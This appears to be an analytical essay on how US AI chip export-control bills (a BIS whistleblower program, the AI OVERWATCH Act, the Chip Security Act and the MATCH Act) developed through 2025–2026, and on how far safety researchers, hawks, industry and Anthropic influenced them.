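On 14 March 2025, IAPS answered a White House request for suggestions for the AI Action Plan. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends in one sentence that BIS set up a whistleblower program and fund it with penalties on violators. Rounds and Warner introduced a bill with both features 27 days later. In its year-end letter, IAPS claimed that the bill had incorporated its research on "a proposed BIS whistleblower program".

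The evidence that IAPS influenced the Rounds–Warner bill is stronger than the evidence that it influenced the Chip Security Act. The whistleblower recommendation in its March document closely matches the Rounds–Warner bill, but the document asked only for a feasibility study of location verification, which Cotton's bill would have made compulsory. CNAS (2025) also suggested that Congress authorize a whistleblower program, but it did so in June, after the bill was introduced. American Compass has recommended one too, and if it did so before April 2025, it could equally have been the source.

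There wasn't much IAPS research to incorporate, though. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), the institute's big smuggling report, made six recommendations, including a chip registry and a larger budget for BIS, but not a whistleblower program. Grunewald's detailed case for rewards came out two months after the bill and presents it as the senators' proposal. IAPS may have given Senate staff a longer memo in private, but its March submission contained only a sentence on the subject.

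Most of the bill's design came from financial law. In 2010 Congress created a whistleblower program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with the same award range of 10% to 30%. In one case, Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money, and the SEC awarded three insiders $83 million, or 20%. The program has awarded $2.2 billion in total, from which Grunewald calculates that whistleblowers have helped bring in $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties, though the SEC would presumably have caught some of the violators anyway. A Senate lawyer could have adapted much of the bill from the SEC program without reading anything by IAPS.

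An even closer precedent is the whistleblower program that FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial crimes bureau, has had since 2020. Congress amended it at the end of 2022, as the legal alert *A New Era of Export Control and Sanctions Enforcement* explains. IAPS's brief notes that the program now covers sanctions violations and that BIS has encouraged people to report export violations to FinCEN. But the program pays no award if BIS is the only agency that imposes a penalty. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), a law firm's post on whistleblower.law, makes filling this gap its main argument for the bill. Whistleblower lawyers or BIS officials could have noticed the gap without help from AI researchers.

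Still, IAPS is a plausible source, since four weeks is long enough to adapt an existing law. IAPS could also have heard that Senate staff were working on the idea and decided to support it. A dated email would show which happened.

The sponsors' reasons don't show whether safety advocates deserve credit for the bill either. In *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips* (2025), Sen. Mark Warner complained that export violations too often go "unreported and undetected." A China hawk or a safety advocate could say that, so the credit depends on who brought the idea to the senators.

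### From the Senate to the House

Rounds also tried to start the program without a new law. In July 2025 he and Senator Martin Heinrich persuaded the Appropriations Committee to ask the Commerce Department for a report on how such a program could work, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025).

A House version followed at the end of November. Rep. Tom Kean Jr.'s *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips* (2025) lists Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House China committee, as cosponsors. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate passed its own version without objection on 20 May, Fang reported in *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop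 Smuggling* (2026). As of 11 June, the full House had not yet acted on the bill.

The bill had changed in the 13 months since the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025).

| Feature | Introduced in April 2025 | Passed by the Senate in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates for the whistleblower | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
| Length of an investigation | 180 days, unless the case is particularly complex | A "reasonable" time |
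| Penalty of perjury | Not a condition of an award | A condition of an award |
| Individuals who can't qualify | Federal employees doing their jobs, people on a Treasury sanctions list | Also people on two BIS blacklists |
| Website for reports | Must be new | Can be an existing one |

Most of these changes make the program easier for BIS to run, so the Commerce Department, or someone sympathetic to it, probably asked for them. The looser deadlines weaken a feature that Grunewald had stressed. An insider is unlikely to risk a career for a reward that might take ten years to arrive. He had also called the SEC's oath a useful safeguard, and the Senate later added the perjury rule. That could reflect his influence, but the Senate could also have taken the idea from the SEC's public rules.

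The suggestions in IAPS's brief are a more direct test. IAPS wanted BIS to spend the fund only on awards and on running the program, but the Senate's text also allows spending on general enforcement. IAPS wanted criminal fines from Justice Department cases to go into the fund, which the Senate's text doesn't provide for. The Senate also kept an exception IAPS had questioned, which could let people collect an award for information they had obtained by breaking the law.

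The Senate's text does include one word that IAPS had asked for. IAPS had noted that one clause referred to "pending" awards and another to "outstanding" ones, and the Senate's text uses "outstanding" in both. This may be a coincidence, because IAPS seems to have been commenting on the House bill. Its brief says that awards require a penalty of more than $1 million, a rule that appears in the House text, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but not in the Senate's. The chip industry did much better with GAIN, whose revised version addressed seven of its complaints.

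### Reviewing chip sales like arms sales

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, as the administration was moving to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. His first draft would have given Congress a say over any chip at least as capable as the weaker H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The version his committee approved on 21 January divided chips into two groups, which Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) describes in detail.

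The Commerce Department would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving a licence to sell chips such as the H200 to a country of concern, or 60 days before during the summer recess. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. But the president could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.

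Congress has had a similar power over arms sales since the 1970s. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block sales, and none has succeeded. The bargaining happens earlier, when the State Department privately shows a planned sale to the committees, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. If a committee leader objects, the department generally waits. Khawam doubts that this early review would work for chips, because it depends on goodwill and the administration opposes the policy behind the bill. The formal notice would at least make each sale public and give its critics a month to object.

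More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell models, would be banned with no waiver. The ban would also cover any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that met the processing thresholds for the H200 group. This would stop Nvidia from designing another chip that fell just below the limit, as it had with the H20.

The ban in the bill's January text has no end date, although some have called it a two-year ban. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, said the bill would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years, Roll Call reported. After 24 months, the Commerce Department could change the performance thresholds, but only if other agencies agreed, it had consulted Congress, and it had found that the change wouldn't harm national security. The 24 months would begin when the administration sent Congress a strategy for keeping America's lead in AI over China, so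 any delay in sending the strategy would prolong the ban.

The bill would also cancel existing licences for these sales and stop new ones until two weeks after Congress received that strategy. This may be its most powerful provision for the H200, because it would undo approvals the administration had already given, without Congress having to block each sale in a separate vote.

### Mast's reasons and the bill's sources

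Mast told his committee that Jensen Huang could sell as many chips as he liked if they were only for war games on Xbox, but that these chips concerned "the future of military warfare". In a committee statement, he said the bill would keep them from "Chinese commie spies". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) shows that he compared the bill to existing oversight of arms sales when he introduced it. These are a China hawk's reasons, and they don't depend on any fear of runaway AI.

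Mast's committee also reviews arms sales, so its staff didn't need a think tank to explain the procedure. The bill took its exemption for "trusted" American companies from GAIN. The outright ban probably came partly from Meeks, who had introduced a bill in December to prohibit sales of the most advanced chips, including the H200. He welcomed the addition of the stricter group to Mast's text. Mast's willingness to compromise with him probably contributed to the 42–2 vote.

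Republicans and Democrats still disagreed about the H200. The committee rejected, along party lines, a Democratic amendment stating that selling it to China endangered national security. Republicans were evidently willing to support restrictions proposed by their own chairman, but not to criticize Trump's decision.

Outside experts could have helped with the performance thresholds. A threshold set slightly too high would let through the chips Mast wanted to stop, and writing one takes technical knowledge that few committee staff have. But Mast credited the administration with technical assistance, and the committee had also hosted a Horizon fellow who worked on export controls. Even if researchers helped with the thresholds, Mast and Meeks were more clearly responsible for the bill's structure.

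Hawkish groups also supported the bill. FDD Action (2026) emphasized China's military and intelligence services in its endorsement, which came on the day of the committee vote, too late to shape the text the committee approved.

### Did Amodei's meetings lead to the Senate version?

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then met privately with Elizabeth Warren. Later that day, Warren told reporters that she and Jim Banks would introduce a Senate version of Mast's bill. Axios' headline, *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*, links the meetings to the announcement. Warren said that she and Amodei had discussed keeping advanced chips in the United States, as well as AI safety.

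Warren met Amodei before the announcement, but almost certainly after she and Banks had decided to work on a bill. By the announcement, she had a Republican partner and could explain how the new bill related to both Mast's and GAIN, which she said it would "re-work". She is very unlikely to have agreed all this with Banks in the few hours after the meeting. They had fought for GAIN together the previous autumn, and Mast's committee had approved his bill nearly three weeks earlier. However, Axios doesn't say when they decided, so an earlier conversation with Anthropic could have played a part.

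Amodei may have affected the timing of the announcement. Reporters were waiting outside a meeting about chip exports, which gave Warren a good opportunity to talk about her bill. She also said that day that she would join Tom Cotton's chip-tracking bill, the Chip Security Act. If Amodei persuaded her, he brought the bill a valuable Democratic supporter, but she may have decided that earlier too.

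He could also have influenced the bill's text, since Banks and Warren didn't introduce it until 30 April, 11 weeks after the meeting. Cotton, Pete Ricketts, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto cosponsored it. FDD Action (2026) says it requires certifications from the Commerce Department and 30 days' notice to Congress. The certifications might be left over from those GAIN would have required from sellers. A draft dated early February would show whether there was anything left for Anthropic to add.

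Amodei's support is also hard to classify. He has compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", which is an argument about danger as much as competition, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the restrictions. Rounds, who commented on Amodei's visit that day, said that Amodei and Huang disagreed about sales to China but both wanted America to lead in AI.

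### Where outside researchers can make a difference

Researchers had an unusually good chance to influence the whistleblower bill. Senators who worried about smuggling had no fixed plan for getting better tips from insiders, and there was already a tested model in financial law. No company wanted to publicly defend keeping smuggling secret, so a one-sentence recommendation could plausibly lead to a bill. Mast, by contrast, already had a familiar procedure and a presidential decision he wanted to constrain. A think tank could have improved his thresholds, but it had little to add to his reasons for acting.

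A bill that passes the Senate without objection is one that many people could have proposed. If Rounds's staff would have found the SEC model themselves a few months later, IAPS sped up the bill by only that long. The research on location verification was harder to replace, because someone had to work out how to measure a chip's distance and how a smuggler could fool the system. The whistleblower bill is more clearly linked to a recommendation, but the researchers' technical work on chip location probably mattered more.

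Researchers also have to consider how much each bill would achieve. Say a supporter of tighter controls values the AI OVERWATCH Act 20 times as highly as the whistleblower program. Raising the whistleblower bill's chance of becoming law by 20 percentage points is then worth as much as raising the AI OVERWATCH Act's chance by one. A small research group can probably achieve the 20-point increase more easily, because it can offer specialist knowledge but few votes. A company whose chief executive can meet the senators in person might reasonably work on the AI OVERWATCH Act instead.

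## The chip bills in the 2027 defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, after the bill had waited ten months for a vote, according to the House bill's public record. By early December, the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act had all got past the stage at which negotiators dropped GAIN a year earlier. Safety groups campaigned for chip provisions in both years, so comparing the two years gives some idea of how much their support mattered.

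### What the committee approved

The May 2025 bill allowed almost any kind of security mechanism, and the copy posted by the House Select Committee on the CCP gives no examples. Later drafters listed which mechanisms would count.

| Term | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for checks | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, with an assessment first |
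| Methods named | None | Audits or inventories, company certifications, pings | Audits or inventories, company attestations, pings | Audits or inventories, company attestations, pings |
| What a check must show | Where the chip is | Where the chip is | Whether someone diverted it | Whether someone diverted it |
| Stronger features later | Mandatory if appropriate | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional | Optional |
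| Reports of suspected diversion | Mandatory within 180 days | Mandatory within one year | Mandatory within one year | Optional |

The change in what a check must show may matter more than the extra six months. An auditor can count the chips in a Malaysian data center and confirm that nobody has diverted them yet, but a smuggler could move them a week later. With pings, the chips would stop responding on time as soon as they moved, giving BIS a reason to investigate long before the next audit.

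The committee also loosened the wording on feasibility. It kept the May bill's limit to techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, but added that the checks had to be reliable only "to the maximum extent practicable". An exporter could argue that checking a particular site was impracticable, and the department would have to decide how strictly to enforce the requirement.

The May bill required the department to mandate, within about three years of enactment, any stronger mechanism it found appropriate. The committee text, as Rehman noticed, lets the department decide whether to require one, and the process could take four years. Whether features such as tamper protection are required would therefore depend much more on who runs the department.

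The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the government about $12 million over its first few years, and that the cost to private companies would fall below the legal threshold for an expensive mandate. These low estimates make it hard to call the bill a serious burden, at least in its softened form.

### Who asked for the changes

Most of the softening happened eight months before the committee voted. A draft substitute dated 15 July 2025 already had the main concessions of Huizenga's August redraft, including the one-year deadline and the alternatives to pings. The file runs deleted and new words together, as in "180 daysone year", which shows what the drafter was changing. The numbering suggests the drafter also cut the study of workload verification.

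The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group TechNet and others wrote to the committee that same month. Transformer reported that they called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before Congress legislated. Transformer doesn't give the letter's exact date, so it may have come after the draft, though the companies could have complained privately in May or June. Rehman's guess that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines looks likely, but the only evidence is the timing and the companies' interest in a delay. Someone on the committee's side presumably decided that a year and a choice of methods would be enough.

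The longer deadline helped chipmakers, but it also helped BIS, which would have to write the rule. No safety group had an obvious reason to ask for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defended the audit option, but only after the draft appeared.

Safety-minded researchers can more plausibly be credited with the wording on pings. Their term "landmark server" was already in the July draft, within ten weeks of Senator Cotton introducing the bill.

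Despite the concessions, the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Three months after the vote, the bill's House sponsor offered another concession, proposing to attach a new version to the 2027 defense bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The Commerce Department would first assess which mechanisms were technically feasible and cost-effective. It would have 210 days to report to Congress, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to finish it. It would require checks only "to the extent consistent with" its own recommendations, and could waive them if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

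Huizenga's feasibility review is the closest any sponsor came to what the industry asked for. The trade groups had wanted the review done before any law passed, but he wrote it into the legislation itself, with a deadline. The department would have only 60 days between its report and its proposed rule, which is very fast for a rule that affects every major AI chipmaker.

Huizenga's amendment also exempts chips in the United States from all its requirements. The May bill hadn't covered those chips either, but an explicit exemption would make it harder for a later administration to extend the records to American data centers. That would matter more to someone who wanted to monitor dangerous training runs than to a China hawk.

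It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment before passing its defense bill on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote on the bill as 219 to 206, while the Congressional Research Service gives it as 216 to 212.

### The campaigns of 2026

China hawks and conservatives were prominent at every stage of the 2026 campaign. The lobbying group FDD Action endorsed the bill the day before the committee vote. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's best chips at the time. It also argues that BIS can't keep up with smuggling on this scale without technical help.

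In June, David Feith, a former National Security Council official whom President Trump fired in 2025, asked the Senate Banking Committee to pass a "historic package" of six bills. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) argued mostly from rivalry with China. He also called Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, a warning about AI-enabled hacking and expected similar moments in biology. Safety advocates make much the same argument, but Feith used it to explain why the United States shouldn't help China build such systems, and he accepted light regulation at home.

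The Center for AI Safety Action Fund made a similar national security case in its endorsement, which mentions Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs but no danger from AI itself. The group also answered the trade associations, which had said companies must validate location checks "at a global deployment scale" before the bill took effect. It called this a Catch-22 because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it.

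Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) endorsed all three bills in July. On 27 August three right-leaning groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, asked the House Republican leaders to keep them in the final defense bill. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that the White House and the tech industry opposed the bills. American Compass had written to senators with ARI the year before. Its co-signers this time were two groups that Republicans would find hard to dismiss as doomers, though there is no evidence that it chose them for that reason.

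Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology also wrote to congressional leaders. They predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals" and bigger chip deals for American companies, according to NBC News. The six had a financial interest in the bill, since they could expect to sell more tracking services if it became law. Still, the letter let members of Congress cite some businesses that disagreed with the chip industry.

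Industry groups opposed the bills in a 3 September letter to congressional leaders, led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. They wrote that even "creating the impression of deepening U.S. government control over American technology" would do harm. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) notes that Anthropic was an exception to the industry's opposition. Beijing also objected. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described putting the three bills in the defense package as an escalation of the rivalry over technology.

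Most of this campaign would have gone ahead without the safety groups, but the conservatives depended on technical work by others. The Foundation for American Innovation supported its case with a working location check that a small team of software engineers had built on Nvidia's H100 in a few weeks. A Heritage Foundation commentary in May also mentioned the H100 demonstrations. The location-checking research reached Republicans partly through people whose main interest was China.

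### What Nvidia said in private

The industry's best argument was that nobody knew whether location checks would work. On 12 November 2026, Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own technical staff thought they would. He said that when he discussed the bill's requirements with the company's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

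Foster's account is believable, although he co-sponsors the bill and so had a reason to remember the conversation in its favour. In December 2025 Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips, and it confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based checks were "technically feasible to develop". Newsroom America reports that the company hadn't publicly confirmed that the technology already existed. The two reports are compatible, because a company can consider a system feasible without claiming to have one that smugglers can't beat.

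Nvidia had also softened its earlier denials of smuggling. In October 2026 the company told MIT Technology Review that authorities and journalists had found an insignificant amount compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). But in June Feith had told the Senate, citing an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI, that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. The median, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total.

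On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia was also creating a team for national security and global intelligence. TechRadar reported in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia would use the tool to verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections, and would also make its own physical checks.

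The requirement was still much weaker than the bill. Nvidia announced no start date or penalties, and it could drop the policy at any time. The software covered just over 100,000 chips, about 1.5% of the 6.89 million top-end Nvidia chip equivalents that the Institute for Progress had forecast the United States would produce in 2026. The comparison is rough because the 100,000 include less powerful models. A smuggler who diverts servers before anyone installs them in a data center would never have to run the software.

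Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to CSET researchers cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily accurate enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China. In September, CSET had concluded that pings were the cheapest of the bill's options.

After the announcement, it was hard for Nvidia to keep arguing that tracking was infeasible. The company may have been trying to satisfy lawmakers before Huang testified, or preparing for a law it expected to pass. Foster, the most safety-minded sponsor of the Chip Security Act, was not satisfied with it and said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. His bill would require every advanced chip to verify a licence to operate before it could connect. This resembles the boot-up rule that Cotton and Huizenga left out of their 2025 bills.

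### The approval on 3 December

Shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang, Senator Tim Scott gave the three bills the last approval they needed. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had undergone "minimal changes". At that point congressional leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it, so none of the three was law.

Eastland describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so the alternative to pings seems to have survived. Without the text, it is impossible to tell whether the negotiators used the committee's version, Huizenga's assessment-first version or something closer to Cotton's bill.

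The AI OVERWATCH Act, which gives Congress a say over chip sales, would also block sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwells to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The version the House committee approved in January would have banned such sales with no end date. But the negotiators' version would restrict Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, which a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, had addressed. That bill was also in Feith's package.

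The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. Senator Pete Ricketts introduced it with Chuck Schumer, Jim Risch and Andy Kim. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then apply US controls to companies in those countries if their governments didn't adopt similar rules. An earlier version would have stopped ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, from sending staff to maintain certain machines already in China. The negotiated version would require companies to get American permission for that work. The Dutch government had objected to the bill. ASML expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so even this small change could be valuable to it.

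Few of these provisions look like the work of safety advocates. The remote-access rules come closest, because they concern who can train powerful models, but they apply to Chinese companies. Hawks also had reason to want these rules, since a Chinese company that rents a Blackwell chip in Malaysia gets most of the benefit of owning one.

### Why 2026 went differently

The negotiators dropped GAIN but kept the 2026 chip bills, even though GAIN had seemed to be in a stronger position than its successor. The Senate had passed the defense bill that contained GAIN. It hadn't debated the package that contained the 2026 bills, because Democrats had blocked that year's defense bill in July over military action against Iran and the level of spending. Explanations of how the bills got into the Senate's package don't explain why the negotiators kept them after dropping GAIN.

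President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China gave Congress a reason to act, but Nvidia sold very few of the chips there. According to Feith, China had received none by April 2026. The Commerce Department granted licences in May, but Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its second-quarter data center revenue. By November it had stopped selling them there. Trump's decision helps explain why Representative Mast wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act, but it doesn't explain the Chip Security Act, which was written before the decision.

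The weak sales may also have mattered because they left Nvidia with less to lose from a ban. China was buying few of its data center chips, though the company still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

The Super Micro smuggling charges of March 2026 fit the Chip Security Act better. The three people charged included a co-founder of the company, and the alleged scheme was worth $2.5 billion. Feith said it would be the largest export-control case in US history. The Foreign Affairs Committee voted later that month, and Representative Moolenaar cited the charges when he praised the bill, according to Asianet Newsable. The charges may have prompted the committee to schedule the vote, and they made the bill awkward to vote against. But the July 2025 draft already contained the main compromises, and the committee had approved AI OVERWATCH by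 42 to 2 in January, so most members already supported chip controls before the charges.

Nvidia lost standing at a time that could explain the course of the negotiations. The scandal over Jensen Huang's affair broke on 29 October, when *The New York Times* reported on his ties to Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer already facing smuggling allegations. Jensen Huang acknowledged the affair on 8 November and resigned four days later. Lau and colleagues report that he returned 11 days after resigning, after Trump lobbied the board. Foster said the scandal had increased his colleagues' support for the bill.

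The scandal can't explain why the Senate's package included the bills, because they had been in it since July. It did affect the private talks, where Nvidia and the White House had defeated GAIN the year before. This time Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face three congressional committees, and the company was signalling that it was open to limits on sales to US adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Marketplace that he expected a deal in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips, but nobody has reported one.

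The bills also had more support from committee chairmen in the House than GAIN had. Mast, the chair of Foreign Affairs, had written AI OVERWATCH, and his committee had held recorded votes on both chip bills. No House committee had voted on GAIN when the negotiators dropped it. Less changed in the Senate, where Roger Wicker, the Armed Services chair, had already supported GAIN in 2025. Scott's consent is hard to separate from the scandal, because he gave it just before questioning Huang on national television, when blocking the bills would have looked strange.

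The milder content of the bills probably helped as well. GAIN could have blocked sales that the administration wanted, while AI OVERWATCH would mostly write into law a ban on Blackwell sales that Trump had already said he supported. The Chip Security Act followed up on a passage in his AI Action Plan. But the White House still opposed all three in August, when the main concessions in the Chip Security Act were more than a year old. David Sacks had left the White House by then, so his departure doesn't explain the change either.

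The midterm elections may have changed that calculation. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Senator Warren, the top Democrat on the Banking Committee, backed all three bills. Anyone who blocked the bills in December could therefore expect a Democratic Congress to take them up again in January, perhaps with Foster's operating licences added. This gave Republicans who preferred the milder version good reason to pass it in December. No reporting shows that the negotiators reasoned this way, but some of them probably did.

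The remaining possible explanation is advocacy. Safety groups used much the same methods in both years, mostly endorsements, letters and arguments about China, so their public campaign does not explain the different results well. They had more help in 2026, when conservative groups formed a wider coalition and Anthropic was spending about twice as much on lobbying per quarter as it had a year earlier. But their opponents had also grown stronger. Nvidia had increased its lobbying, and the trade groups behind the September letter represented most of the leading AI companies.

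The groups' advocacy could have had more effect in 2026 even if they did nothing differently. Suppose they again raised the bills' chance of reaching the negotiations from 75% to 80%, as in the invented GAIN example. If the bills had a 40% chance of surviving the negotiations, the groups' work added 2 percentage points to their overall chance. If the scandal and the elections raised that 40% to 80%, the same work added 4 points. The hawks had done more work than the groups, and its effect would have doubled too.
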